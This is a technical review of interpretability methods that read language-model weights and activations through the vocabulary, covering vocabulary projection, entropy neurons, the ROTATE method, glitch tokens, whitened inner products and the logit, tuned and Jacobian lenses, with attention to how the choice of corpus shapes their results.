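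Part of this result is almost guaranteed. The top token came from the semantic feature's own list, and removing a vector that points toward a token's column in W_U will change that token's logit unless later layers compensate. Removing semantic features also changed the output far more by a second measure, which is fairer because it covers the whole vocabulary. But the main measure ignores whether the logit rose or fell, so it doesn't confirm that a feature promotes its token. Liu and Deng also point out that the test can't check the input lists, because removing a feature doesn't show what activates it.

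They describe their framework as requiring no activation data. That is true of the two projections, but the sparse autoencoders, like the transcoders in WeightLens, were trained on activations.

Many features without a clear token list still have a function. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder weights by the W_Q and W_K of the next layer's heads and found features that strongly affect where those heads attend. Removing such a feature changed the attention pattern much more than removing a comparison feature did. This projection can show that one feature makes a head attend to another, but we can't use it to name either feature because it uses neither W_E nor W_U.

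### Combining the two descriptions

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes each contribute to a good description of it. In one of their examples, a feature activates on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest expressions like “trade war” and “bidding war”, which neither suggests alone.

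They compared three ways of describing a feature. The usual way is to give a language model the texts that activate the feature most. The second is to give it the top and bottom tokens from vocabulary projection. The third is to amplify the feature on a few random texts and list the tokens whose logits change most. They then tested each description in two ways.

- *Input test.* A language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and others that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more.
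- *Output test.* The model under study wrote texts with this feature amplified, and others with two random features amplified. The description passed if a language model could pick out the texts that belonged to it, which happens a third of the time by chance.

Activating texts gave better results on the input test, while the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. Combining the methods worked best overall, and for Gemma-2 it improved results on both tests by 6 to 10% over the best single method. For one set of Gemma-2 features, a combination of the two output-based methods was only 3.5 points behind activating texts on the input test and took far less computation. So W_U often gives a fair, though indirect, idea of what activates a feature.

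Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions from activating texts with those from vocabulary projection for 100 features of Gemma-2, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The projection gives a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

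Gur-Arieh and colleagues' strongest evidence for the weight-based lists concerns "dead" features, which don't activate on any text in a large dataset. They took 1,850 such features and made prompts from the tokens on each feature's lists, including the lists from amplification. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, one token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. They tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature, so luck may explain some successes. Even so, the lists led to activating inputs that weren't in the dataset, which is one of the main advantages people hope to get from analyzing weights.

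### Neurons that change confidence

Vocabulary projection is least useful for a neuron that writes in directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. Every token then scores close to zero, so the neuron appears to do nothing. But sorting the tokens by score still produces a top ten, and someone who sees only the tokens may not notice how small the scores are.

Such a neuron can still affect the output through the normalization before W_U. For example, take a model with two tokens and a stream of three numbers. The model divides the stream by its length. The logit for “cat” is then ten times the first number and the logit for “dog” is ten times the second. The third number has no effect on either logit. Now suppose that a neuron adds 12 to the third number:

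| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Logits for “cat” and “dog” | 8 and 6 | 3.1 and 2.3 |
| Probabilities | 88% and 12% | 68% and 32% |

The neuron's projection is zero for both tokens, and “cat” remains the more likely one. But the model is much less confident.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. A few neurons in the last layer have large output weights that lie almost entirely in these directions. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after entropy, the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities.

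To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while preventing the normalization from adjusting. This made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

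These neurons seem to work as a hedge. One of them slightly increases the loss when GPT-2 small is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. On repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict, limiting this neuron's activation reduced output entropy by up to 70%.

Analysts can miss these neurons when they rely on the token list and ignore normalization, but other calculations on the weights can reveal them. An analyst can compute how strongly W_U amplifies each direction and look for neurons with large output weights in the directions it amplifies least. Like counting copying heads, this doesn't require token names.

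Finding the neurons this way doesn't establish what they do, however. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined sparse autoencoder features in the same weak directions and found that some strongly affect entropy while others have hardly any effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 with versions without LayerNorm and confirmed that the neurons act through LayerNorm's scaling, with little change in which tokens the model predicts. But the neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that fixing entropy neurons at a constant value changes whether a model answers from its prompt or from knowledge learned in training more often than fixing random neurons does.

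Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons act through W_U, but recognizing the pattern in their effect on the logits requires token counts. Stolfo and colleagues took the counts from the Pile, the training data of the Pythia models, so they used information about the input distribution.

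One such neuron in Pythia 410M moves the model's predictions closer to the overall word frequencies, even though its output weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, and the neuron corrects this. Without a run of the model, the weights and word counts would have suggested the opposite effect, because the result depends on what the rest of the model predicts on real text.

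## Using the vocabulary in place of a dataset to find features

A neuron's token list can be hard to read because many neurons serve several unrelated purposes. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, for example, has to do with riding, platforms and schools. Researchers usually separate such mixtures by training a sparse autoencoder on many activations. Avrahamy and colleagues instead use ROTATE, a method that searches near the neuron's weights for directions that single out a few tokens. The search relies heavily on the vocabulary but uses no text.

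### Kurtosis

To measure how strongly a direction singles out a few tokens, ROTATE multiplies it by W_U and computes the kurtosis of the resulting scores. Kurtosis reflects how much of the variation in a list of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For scores z_t with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

average of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3.

Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. For example, here are two possible lists of scores for a vocabulary of ten tokens, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

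| Scores | Average fourth power | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens at 1, five at −1 | 1 | −2 |
| One token at 3, nine at −1/3 | 8.1 | 5.1 |

In the second list, the one high-scoring token accounts for almost the whole average, because its score raised to the fourth power is 81, and the fourth powers of the other nine scores add up to only 0.1.

Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether high kurtosis goes with a single clear concept by measuring it in neurons that earlier research had linked to one concept each. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2 7B, and at the 95th in OLMo 7B. In OLMo-2 7B, kurtosis was near zero when the weights were random and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

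### Splitting a neuron into channels

ROTATE works on one weight vector w at a time.

1. It rotates w into a new vector v of the same length, starting with a random rotation.
2. It multiplies v by W_U and computes the kurtosis of the scores.
3. It adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce the loss −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalizes v for drifting away from w, and λ sets the balance.
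4. When the loss stops improving, it saves v as a "vocabulary channel". It then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count.
5. It returns to w and repeats the process, 50 times in all.

The rotation is strictly a reflection, I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where h is the vector the program adjusts. A single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty for drifting keeps a channel close to the neuron.

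Without masking, the search kept returning to the same direction, and 20 rounds accounted for only 19% of the length of the weight vector, compared with 78% with masking. The results were fairly stable across searches from different random starting points, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching channels.

For example, in one layer 18 neuron of Llama-3.1 8B, some channels of the input weights have top tokens about instructions, loyalty and control. The top tokens for channels of its output weights include “follow”, “orders” and “obedience”.

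Ordinary vocabulary projection would miss most of these tokens. In 20 Gemma-2 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's original list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds something new, and it does rule out a reordering of the original list. But randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the neuron's original scores give almost no evidence for these tokens. Tests of the neuron's behavior are therefore needed to show whether the channels describe it.

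### Testing the channels

The main tests covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For comparison, the researchers described each neuron by the sparse autoencoder features closest to its weights.

- *Faithfulness.* A language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the first group activated the neuron significantly more.
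- *Completeness.* The researchers took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched the residual stream on each. A language model then had to pick that channel's description out of five, with the other four taken from other neurons.

| | Llama-3.1, layer 18 | Llama-3.1, layer 22 | Gemma-2, layer 4 | Gemma-2, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
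| Faithfulness, better autoencoder baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Completeness, better autoencoder baseline | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |
| Completeness, chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every column, though the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they had been trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose single neurons. The results also show that the search matters. A simpler method, which takes the top 50 tokens of the original list as one channel, masks them and takes the next 50, reached only 10% faithfulness and 4% completeness on Gemma-2.

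When the researchers removed the channel that best matched a text from the weights, the neuron's activation on that text fell toward zero. Removing other channels had little effect. This is partly a result of the setup, because they had assigned texts to channels by how well the two matched.

For output weights, they scaled the weight vector up to the size of a token embedding, inserted it into a short prompt as if it were a token, and let the model generate text. Removing a channel lowered the share of that channel's top tokens in the text by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel raised the share by 14 to 24% on average, but the effect varied widely between cases.

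Finally, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels into one description per neuron and had a language model compare it with other methods' descriptions. On texts that activated the neuron moderately, ROTATE won 63 to 69% of comparisons with a method that writes and scores descriptions based on the most activating texts. On the most activating texts, it was about even with a method that combines such texts with vocabulary projection. This pattern makes sense, because descriptions based on a neuron's strongest responses may miss what it does on other texts.

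However, the judge's instructions probably helped ROTATE. Under them, a description should win if any one of its themes fit the text, and the judge should not penalize it for the others. ROTATE's descriptions draw on dozens of channels and often list many themes. One description mentions workplace interactions, logins and cardinal directions, among others.

### The vocabulary as a sample

ROTATE resembles an older method called independent component analysis, which can separate the voices in a room using recordings from several microphones. The values in a recording of mixed voices tend to be closer to a normal distribution than those of a single voice, so the method searches for combinations of the recordings whose values, over thousands of moments, are least like a normal distribution. Kurtosis is one way to measure how much the values differ from a normal distribution.

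Avrahamy and colleagues point out this similarity but say that ROTATE "has no observations", because it works on a single weight vector. The search uses no texts or activations, but it still computes kurtosis over many numbers, the products v · u_t, one for each column u_t of W_U. These columns, of which Gemma-2 has 256,000, take the place of the thousands of moments in the recording.

The kurtosis of a direction v depends only on v and W_U, not on the neuron. The vocabulary therefore determines which directions look like concepts, and the neuron's weights determine which of these are close enough to count as part of the neuron.

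One of the paper's baselines treats token embeddings as observations and applies independent component analysis to those most similar to a neuron's weights and those most opposed to them. This baseline performed no better than chance, so ROTATE's way of using the vocabulary has advantages, but both methods depend on the vocabulary as their sample.

The search doesn't need to know what the tokens are, because shuffling the columns of W_U leaves the kurtosis unchanged. The token table comes in only when someone wants to name the channels. It helps to list separately what each stage of the study used:

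| Stage | What it used |
|---|---|
| Finding channels | The neuron's weights, W_U and a list of faulty tokens to ignore |
| Naming them | The token table, up to five strongly activating texts per channel, and a language model's knowledge of words |
| Testing the names | Activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, sentences written by a language model, and runs with modified weights |

“Data-free” is a reasonable description of the first stage. The researchers even tuned the search without text by checking how much of the weight vector the channels covered and how distinct they were. But the faithfulness and completeness scores depend on all three stages, so they don't measure how well descriptions based on tokens alone would do. One of the autoencoder baselines got its descriptions from the same combination of tokens and texts, so that comparison is fair.

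The researchers also used some outside knowledge to choose layers. In Llama-3.1, they picked layers where earlier work had found the residual stream to be well aligned with W_U, and some of that work involved running models on text. In other layers of the two models, faithfulness was 43 to 50% and completeness 36 to 44%, still above chance. The researchers acknowledge that ROTATE can't find functions unrelated to particular tokens, such as those of neurons that regulate confidence.

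### Tokens that training hardly touched

The list of faulty tokens was necessary because the search often ended at “glitch tokens”, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. A well-known example is “ SolidGoldMagikarp”, from the GPT-2 tokenizer. Such tokens can cause a model to produce garbled text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace the problem to developers building the tokenizer separately, often from different text than the model's training data. A single document can be enough to create a token. One document in the data used to build the tokenizer for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, repeated a long string of placeholder text, and several tokens in the vocabulary are pieces of that string.

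Apart from weight decay, which some developers use to shrink all weights, training on a text changes only the rows of W_E for tokens in that text. The row of a token that never occurs therefore stays at its small starting value or shrinks toward zero. Training does change that token's column in W_U, because each step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. The columns of tokens that are never right all move in much the same way and end up pointing in a similar direction.

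Land and Bartolo use these traces to find glitch tokens from the weights. They look for rows of W_E with small norms, or for columns of W_U that resemble those of known unused tokens. In OLMo, whose training data is public, these measures correlated closely with how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. So both matrices, like GPT-2's embeddings, contain some information about token frequency.

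To confirm their candidates, they prompted each model to repeat each candidate token and checked whether the model gave it a probability of at least 1%. Llama 3 8B failed on 556 of the 2,540 candidates tested, and Gemma 2B on 3,161 of 5,117. Most models failed on between 0.1% and 1% of their vocabulary.

A small group like this can greatly affect kurtosis. Suppose a direction gives 556 of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens one score and all the others another. Its kurtosis is about 226, even if the 556 tokens have nothing in common except that the model never learned to use them. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known glitch tokens from the start for this reason. Land and Bartolo confirmed such tokens by prompting models, so using a list of them brings a little observed behavior into the search. Masking every token that looks suspicious in the weights would probably work about as well.

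### Counting each token once

Even without glitch tokens, the vocabulary is a sample drawn from text. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data Mixture Inference*. The algorithm splits a large body of text into words and then into bytes, the smallest units of stored text. It joins the most frequent pair of neighboring units, say "th" and "e", into a new token, then counts again and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size.

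Hayase and colleagues used the order of these merges to estimate the makeup of the text each tokenizer was trained on. They estimated that the text was 99% English for GPT-2 and 63% code for GPT-3.5. Llama 3's tokenizer reuses the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 more, learned from text that was 48% non-English.

The list of tokens is less informative without the order of the merges, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains. ROTATE doesn't use the order, but text frequencies still determine which tokens exist, and so how many entries each subject has. For example, “ride”, “Ride”, “riding”, “rides” and “ridden” are five entries for one idea, while an idea that always takes several tokens to express has no entry of its own. A tokenizer built from other text would therefore give ROTATE a different sample.

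Once a token is in the vocabulary, ROTATE counts it exactly once. That may seem neutral, but it amounts to assuming that all tokens are equally common. In the second list of scores above, one token scored 3 and the other nine scored −1/3. We can weight each token by its share of a text instead:

| Share of the text made up by the high-scoring token | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 |
| 10%, the same as counting each token once | 5.1 |
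| 50% | −2 |

The weights and scores are the same in all three rows, but the direction seems highly selective when the token is rare and not selective at all when the token makes up half the text.

Real word frequencies differ far more than this. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) report in *Zipfian Whitening* that “the” makes up almost 6% of English text and is more than a million times as common as “isotropy”. When they drew 50 words at random from a vocabulary, they got mostly rare ones such as “scintillation” and “hexahedron”. Drawing from running text gave them “the”, “of” and “for”.

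The results of whitening, which evens out the spread of the vectors, can depend on whether words are weighted by frequency. One test used GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. The score was 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with whitening that counted each word once, and 66.9 with whitening that weighted words by frequency.

This doesn't mean that ROTATE should use frequencies too. Comparing sentences is a different task, and someone looking for rare concepts may have good reason to weight rare tokens as heavily as common ones. But computing a kurtosis or a covariance over the vocabulary requires choosing weights, and W_U doesn't determine the right ones.

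### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make this choice openly in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They represent a concept by the difference between columns of W_U, such as the column for "queen" minus the column for "king". To tell whether two concepts are related, the researchers need an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product isn't an obvious choice because, as with the embeddings in the four-word example, stretching the space can change the angles without changing the model's output.

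They therefore add a requirement. Two concepts that can vary independently, like male versus female and English versus French, should be at right angles. They also assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it's French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products and choose the simplest,

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

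where C is the covariance matrix of the columns of W_U, with each token counted once. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the columns and then taking ordinary dot products.

In a footnote, they explain that the assumption applies to words drawn from the vocabulary, not from natural text, where the two concepts may be correlated. In the following example of the difference this makes, the first number in each vector stands for French and the second for female.

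| | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Counting each word once | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Text in which the French words mostly refer to men | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

With equal weights, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the French and female directions are at right angles. With the weights in the last row, each coordinate has a variance of 0.24 and their covariance is −0.06, so the cosine between the two directions under the new inner product is 0.25. The concepts now seem related, although the vectors are the same. Park and colleagues want their measure to exclude such accidental correlations in the text, so equal weights suit their purpose.

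Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For all but one, the differences between the vectors of paired words pointed in a common direction, and the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. They also used this inner product to compute vectors that change the model's output. The most likely next word after “Long live the” was “king”, but adding a vector for male to female changed it to “queen”.

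The right angles are weaker evidence than they may seem. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated experiments from a follow-up study and found the same pattern where it shouldn't occur. After whitening, words for joy were nearly at right angles to words for sadness, though opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. Arbitrary groups of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" gave similar results, as did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, and whitening pushes the tokens further apart. The comparison with human ratings by Kozlowski and colleagues suggested that whitening may also remove real associations.

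*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the inner product, treating values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. Given the results for random matrices, such values should count as evidence only if they are clearly closer to zero than the values for arbitrary word groups. The change from “king” to “queen” is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how angles are measured, but finding it required running the model.

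## Reading middle layers, and the text used to fit the lens

Multiplying a vector by W_U is exact in the last layer, because the model does the same thing there. Most neurons and features are in earlier layers, where the resulting token list is informative only if those layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly on activations, using the logit lens. Where the assumption fails, they fit a map from the earlier layer's coordinates to the last layer's, using a body of text.

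### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist. It takes the stream vector h from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Papers on lenses usually write vectors as columns, so W_U comes first and has a row for each token instead of a column.

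nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and found that the top tokens often made sense long before the end. After the words “We train GPT-3, an aut”, one early guess was “oreceptor”. Later layers settled on the right continuation, “oregressive”.

The final stream vector is h plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. This works well if the remaining layers only refine a prediction that is already there, but not if they also change the coordinates. In the four-word example, "cat" is (1, 0) and "car" is (0, 1). Suppose W_U uses the same vectors, and the later layers rotate the stream vector a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (y, −x). If the vector is (0, 1) at the middle layer, it is (1, 0) at the last layer and the model outputs "cat", but the logit lens at the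 middle layer gives "car" the highest score.

The rotation that Elhage and colleagues described was harmless because it applied to every layer and W_U together, but a rotation between two layers is not harmless. nostalgebraist raised this possibility and gave two reasons why GPT-2 might avoid it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn. Weight decay also favors many small changes over one large one. Both reasons suggest that coordinates will be similar across layers, but they don't guarantee it.

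### Activations and weight vectors

The original logit lens requires an input, because h exists only while the model processes a text. Vocabulary projection applies the same multiplication to weights, so it can be done without an input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the work of Dar and colleagues and of Geva and colleagues as the logit lens applied to weights.

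Reading an activation shows what the stream contains at one position in one text, including the contributions of all earlier layers, while reading a weight vector shows only what one component can add.

Mistakes are also easier to catch with activations, because we can compare the lens's prediction with the model's output on the same text. A weight vector has no such output. If its token list is unreadable, the neuron may have no clear function, or its layer may use different coordinates. Either could explain the low share of readable features that Liu and Deng found in Gemma-2's middle layers. Tests on activations therefore help show when to trust token lists for middle-layer weights.

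### Where the logit lens fails

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has a similar design, Belrose and colleagues show an example with no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible next token.

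They also found that the lens is biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. They compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, it was only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B.

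Belrose and colleagues suggest several causes. Later layers' additions may not average to zero, so setting them to zero gives W_U an unusual vector. A few coordinates often vary far more than the rest, and these are unevenly spread across layers. The way coordinates vary together also drifts with depth, often changing sharply at the last layer.

Their tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

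softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)).

In the quarter-turn example, A would be the turn and the lens would give "cat". Fitting the lens means running the model on text and adjusting A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. The text was validation data from the same source as the model's training data where possible, and the Pile for GPT-2 and BLOOM. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and consistently predicted the next token better.

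However, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, tends to skip ahead to the answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to answer “red”. The tuned lens gave “red” from 38% of the way through the model. The logit lens showed “Mars” and then “red”, but produced only fragments before 58%.

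In the first third of the model, they found that A had almost no effect and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's predictions in these layers probably reflect little more than which tokens are common. A weight vector is an addition to the stream, so b doesn't apply to it, and the tuned lens would give nearly the same token list as the logit lens for these layers.

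### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, estimate the map in a different way. Instead of predicting the final output from h, they measure how the final stream vector changes when h changes slightly. The answer is a table of derivatives called the Jacobian, with d rows and d columns. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in one coordinate of h. They average this table over many texts:

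J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

The average covers every position t in a text, every position t′ at or after t, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data.

1. They run the model on a text and store the stream vectors.
2. For each coordinate of the final vector, they work backward through the layers to find how much a small change in h at position t would change it, at that position and later ones.
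3. They average the results over positions and then over texts.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

softmax(W_U norm(J h)).

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the change was measured at the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.

The lens uses an average over texts because the derivative for a single text reflects both the concept that a direction represents and how the model is using that concept in that text. For example, in the prompt “The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is”, strengthening the direction for a spider should raise the logit of “8”, because later layers are computing a number of legs. On most other texts, it should make the model more likely to mention a spider, either immediately or later. Averaging preserves this general tendency and dilutes the effect of the particular question.

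On this prompt, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, with randomly chosen substitutes, the swap produced the answer that fit the substitute in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5. So these directions affect the model's reasoning, at least in many cases.

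*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, reproduces the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. According to the reviewer, the averaged Jacobian has an advantage over the tuned lens because a lens that predicts the final layer also learns the conclusions that later layers usually draw from a concept. A very small change in h isn't enough to trigger those further steps, so the derivative mostly reflects what is already there. But the reviewer calls the averaged Jacobian a crude approximation and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

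One forum report found that the J-lens had no advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2. In the small version, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and in the medium version at 22 of 23. This doesn't directly contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who designed the J-lens to find intermediate concepts and also found it to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But the forum author also tested tokens up to five positions ahead, where one might expect the J-lens to do better, and it again did worse than the logit lens.

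A clearer limitation is that the J-lens can name only single-token concepts. On a text about blackmail, it showed the fragments “black” and “ext”, and for photosynthesis it showed “phot”. Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend it with a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. They found the direction for each word by having Claude write passages that lead up to it, running the model on them and averaging the activations just before the word would appear. This works better for long words, but it requires choosing the vocabulary in advance and adds another body of text to the method.

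### Directions that contain a corpus

Like W_U, the product W_U J has one row per token and d columns. Gurnee and colleagues call its rows J-lens vectors. Apart from normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with h. These vectors are fixed once computed, so an analyst can store them with the weights and take their dot products with any neuron's w_out without running the model.

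Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with weights by finding each neuron's closest match among the J-lens vectors and an equal number of weight vectors from neurons in neighboring layers. In the middle layers, the closest match was a J-lens vector for 60 to 65% of neurons, compared with about 15% in the early layers. This comparison requires no further text, but J already contains averages over 1,000 texts.

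For a single layer, we can write out what those averages are. If the layer has only an MLP and we ignore normalization, it turns h into

h + Σ_n g(w_in,n · h) w_out,n,

where the sum covers the layer's neurons. Suppose that g is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The average derivative is then

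J = I + Σ_n p_n w_out,n w_in,nᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and p_n is the share of positions in the corpus at which neuron n is active. Everything else in this formula comes from the weights. The shares p_n come from running the model on text, and they depend on which text it is. With several layers, J also depends on how often neurons in different layers are active together, and with attention heads it depends on where they attend. So J contains information about both the input distribution and the model's behavior on it.

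Suppose a middle layer represents the idea of a cat by the same direction in every language. One later neuron converts this direction into the output "cat" and is active only in English text, and another converts it into "猫", Chinese for cat, and is active only in Chinese text. The J-lens translates the direction as "cat" if the corpus used to fit it is English, and as "猫" if the corpus is Chinese. If the corpus is 90% English, the result is "cat" even when the model is processing a Chinese sentence.

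Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size and found that the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 texts. They also tried restricting the text, for example by leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, and found no meaningful improvement. These results suggest that sampling error isn't a serious problem, but they don't show what happens with a different kind of corpus, such as text in another language.

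### One hidden state, two languages

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted one J-lens to 100 English web texts and another to 100 Chinese ones. They then ran each model on 80 prompts and applied both lenses to the same stream vectors at the last position of each prompt. Since the model and the vectors were the same, any difference had to come from the lens.

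One prompt reads, in Chinese, “The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is”. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the top token is “London” with the English lens and “伦敦”, the Chinese name for London, with the Chinese lens.

For Ministral, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language, each to a separate set of 100 texts. This let them distinguish the effect of the language from that of the choice of texts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens.

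| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

A sample of 100 texts gives a stable result within one language, but that result doesn't carry over to the other. Qwen had the same problem, with different top tokens on 51 to 80% of prompts. Using 300 texts per lens made little difference. English and German lenses also gave different results, on up to 87% of prompts at one layer, so different scripts can't be the whole explanation.

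The problem also occurs without Jacobians. He and colleagues fitted ridge regressions, which, like the tuned lens, predict later vectors from earlier ones. The English and Chinese versions disagreed on 94% of prompts at layer 24 of Qwen and on 24% at layer 29. The choice of method also matters, since a J-lens and a ridge regression fitted to English text disagreed on 49 to 92% of prompts.

These percentages count only changes in the top token, including changes from a word to its translation. In the example above, either lens is enough to tell whether the model has identified London. The corpus matters much more when the conclusion depends on which word the lens gives.

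### Does the model think in English?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.5 "in some sense" thinks in English in its intermediate layers. They prompted it in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small), and it output "大" (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" (long).

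The results from He and colleagues undermine the part of this argument that relies on the language of the tokens. For 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen, the most frequent script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Whether someone concludes that Qwen thinks in English or in Chinese could thus depend on which lens they used. The split was less common with lenses fitted on 300 texts, and it didn't occur on control prompts whose answers were digits or names with the same form in both languages. Gurnee and colleagues' corpus resembled pretraining data, which is probably mostly English, so an English bias would be expected.

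The swap is stronger evidence because it changed what the model did, which shows that the direction labeled “big” helps produce “大”. But the label comes from the lens, and a lens fitted to Chinese text might assign the label “大” to a very similar direction. The experiment supports the idea that the model uses a representation it can express in both languages, but it doesn't show that this representation is English.

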